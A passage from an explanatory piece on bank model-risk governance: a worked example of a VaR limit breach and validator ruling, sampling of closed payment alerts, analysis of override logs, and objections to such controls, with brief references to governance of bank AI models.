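| Monday, 7 p.m. | Market-risk officer | Receives the breach and blocks further purchases | $100 million |
| Tuesday, noon | Head of the desk | Files the claim, naming the faulty record and predicting a corrected VaR below $2.5 million | $100 million |
| Tuesday, close of trading | Head of the desk | Sells $11 million of shares | $89 million |
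| Wednesday, noon | Head of model validation | Chooses the test and records which result would uphold the claim | $89 million |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Head of model validation | Rules on the claim in writing | Up to $95 million |
| Second Monday, noon | CRO | Decides on a request for a waiver | Up to $100 million |
| Second Friday, 5 p.m. | Head of the desk | Returns below the limit as the waiver expires | Up to $95 million |
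| Three months later | Internal auditor | Reviews the file | No effect |

The sale brings VaR down to $2.49 million, just under the limit. If the head of the desk hasn't sold by the close on Tuesday, the CRO orders the sale on Wednesday morning.

The validator corrects the split, searches the price file for similar errors and asks a colleague to code the calculation independently. The corrected volatility is 1.12%. On the original $100 million of shares, VaR would have been $2.61 million, so the desk was right about the data but still in breach. The validator orders the correction for every desk that holds the shares and does not change the limit. The desk can now hold $95 million of shares, with a VaR of $2.48 million.

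The desk then asks to go back to $100 million, because it needs another $5 million of shares to fill a client's order on the second Thursday. The CRO can check that order, which gives the excess a reason and an end date. The CRO grants the waiver until Friday, caps the holding at $100 million and reports the decision to the board's risk committee. If the order falls through, the desk must sell the extra shares anyway.

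Selling $11 million of shares and later buying them back costs about $22,000 if each trade costs 0.1% of its value. The desk also misses a gain of $220,000 if the shares rise by 2% in the first week, or avoids a loss of the same size if they fall by 2%. A slow validator keeps the desk out of the shares for longer, which gives it a reason to want more validators and to press them for quick, favourable rulings. Traders should therefore have no say in validators' pay or promotion.

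At the look-back, the auditor first grades the decisions using a file with all later prices removed, then looks at what happened. The auditor also checks how many artifact claims the desk has filed that year and how many the validators upheld.

A bank could follow the same steps for a payment with a high fraud score, but it would hold the payment instead of selling shares, and the deadlines would be hours instead of days. However, a validator can't rule on a model the bank can't inspect. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, recommend contracts that let a bank see into a supplier's model and require the supplier to tell the bank when the model changes.

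Duffus and May also argue that a bank can't safely switch off a faulty model without a tested fallback. If the validator had found the VaR model unusable, for example, the desk could have worked under a fixed cap of $90 million of shares until the model was repaired. They cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals in which about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks.

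### Sampling closed alerts

A bank has too many payment alerts to apply this procedure to each one, so it has to check a sample of the closed ones. If the sample is purely random, most of the reviewers' effort goes to alerts that were never close to escalation.

Suppose a bank closes 10,000 alerts. Of these, 1,000 scored just below the cut-off, and 100 of them deserved a report. Only 18 of the other 9,000 did. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 alerts from just below the cut-off, of which about five deserved a report. From that sample, the bank could conclude only that about 2% to 18% of the alerts just below the cut-off deserved a report. If it instead sampled 250 alerts from each group, it could narrow the range to about 6% to 14%.

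The second sample deliberately includes more near misses, so about 5% of its alerts would be real, compared with 1.2% of all closed alerts. The bank must therefore weight the groups by their true sizes.

The person who re-examines an alert shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision. The bank can also add disguised copies of confirmed cases to the queue. If a reviewer dismisses six out of 20, the bank can roughly estimate what share of real cases that reviewer misses. This is hard to estimate from ordinary alerts because so few of them are real.

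A bank can find a problem through sampling and still change nothing, as Bank of America did for years. A bank should therefore decide in advance what result will force a change. For example, it might commit to lowering the threshold within 30 days if more than 5% of the near misses should have been reported.

### How to read an override log

An override log should record the warning, the model version, the exposure, who requested the override, who granted it, the reason and the expiry date. In the look-back, reviewers add whether the override was wrong, meaning that the warning reflected real risk and the evidence at the time didn't justify ignoring it. They also record how much more the firm lost than it would have by acting on the warning.

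Suppose two officers handle 400 warnings from two desks in a year, and auditors review every override.

| | Warnings | Overrides | Override rate | Wrong overrides | Share wrong | Loss per wrong override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equities desk | 240 | 180 | 75% | 9 | 5% | $0.2 million |
| Credit desk | 160 | 80 | 50% | 20 | 25% | $1.5 million |
| Officer A | 200 | 140 | 70% | 11 | 8% | $0.8 million |
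| Officer B | 200 | 120 | 60% | 18 | 15% | $1.3 million |

The credit desk's overrides are the bigger problem, even though a manager who looked only at the override rate would worry about the equities desk. Suppose each correct override saves the bank $50,000 by avoiding a needless sale. The equities desk's 171 correct overrides save about $8.6 million, and its nine wrong ones cost $1.8 million. The credit desk's 60 correct overrides save $3 million, and its 20 wrong ones cost $30 million. The bank should keep overriding most equities warnings and become much stricter about credit.

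Officers A and B were each wrong in 5% of the overrides they granted to the equities desk and 25% of those they granted to the credit desk. Officer B's overall error rate is about twice Officer A's because Officer B granted 60 overrides to each desk, while Officer A granted 120 to equities and 20 to credit. Replacing Officer B with somebody like Officer A would therefore not reduce wrongful overrides. The manager should find out why credit overrides go wrong so often, perhaps because the model's warnings are hard to interpret or because the desk's explanations are unreliable.

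Average losses can also mislead, because one loss may be larger than all the others combined. The log should therefore show how much the firm could have lost on each override, as estimated at the time. An unjustified override still counts as wrong if it earned a profit, because otherwise people would get credit for being lucky.

### Objections

These controls slow a firm down. The desk in the example spent most of a week below the size it wanted, and a bank that used the full procedure for every small breach would waste a lot of time and money. It can instead reserve the procedure for breaches above a certain size or duration and let a risk officer settle the rest.

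A forced sale can also cost more than it saves, which was the worry at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. When selling is very expensive, it makes more sense to freeze the position until the ruling. That is still much safer than letting it grow.

The worry about box-ticking is well founded. By 2008, every bank that Ellul and Yerramilli studied had a chief risk officer, yet many still did badly that year. Similarly, banks did better when their risk committee met often, not simply because they had one. Firms can check for box-ticking by comparing the written reasons for overrides. If 40 out of 50 use identical wording, the officers are probably filling in a form without weighing the evidence. A shorter form that asks for one testable fact may be more useful than a long one.

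Strict controls on overrides make it more tempting to change the model instead. The firm can remove most of that temptation by treating any change to a model, its inputs or a limit as an override if it ends a breach, so that the same people have to approve it and it goes into the same log. The firm's software can also run the last validated version of the model alongside the current one every night and flag large differences in their results.

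Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that periodic validation can't control AI systems that keep retraining after deployment, because their behaviour can drift from the version that somebody tested. Formal governance policies seem uncommon. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, only 24 reported having one. Aldridge and Krawciw also report that 88% of finance professionals had no working framework for AI agents, but that figure deserves little weight because it comes from a self-selected LinkedIn poll.

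The hardest objection to answer is that staff may start to defer to a faulty model. If officers have to explain every override but never an accepted warning, their safest choice is to accept every warning. The firm would then make needless sales, block honest customers and stop using what its staff know about cases the model's data doesn't cover.

The firm can reduce this bias by also sampling the warnings that staff accepted and recording what each false one cost. It can make simple data errors easy to report and give officers credit for overrides that auditors judge sound. It should not set a target for the override rate, because officers could meet it by dismissing or accepting warnings at random. Some bias towards caution will probably remain, since a disaster attracts more blame than a hundred needless sales. That bias may be worth accepting for exposures large enough to threaten the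 firm, but it usually isn't for a routine payment alert or a small loan.
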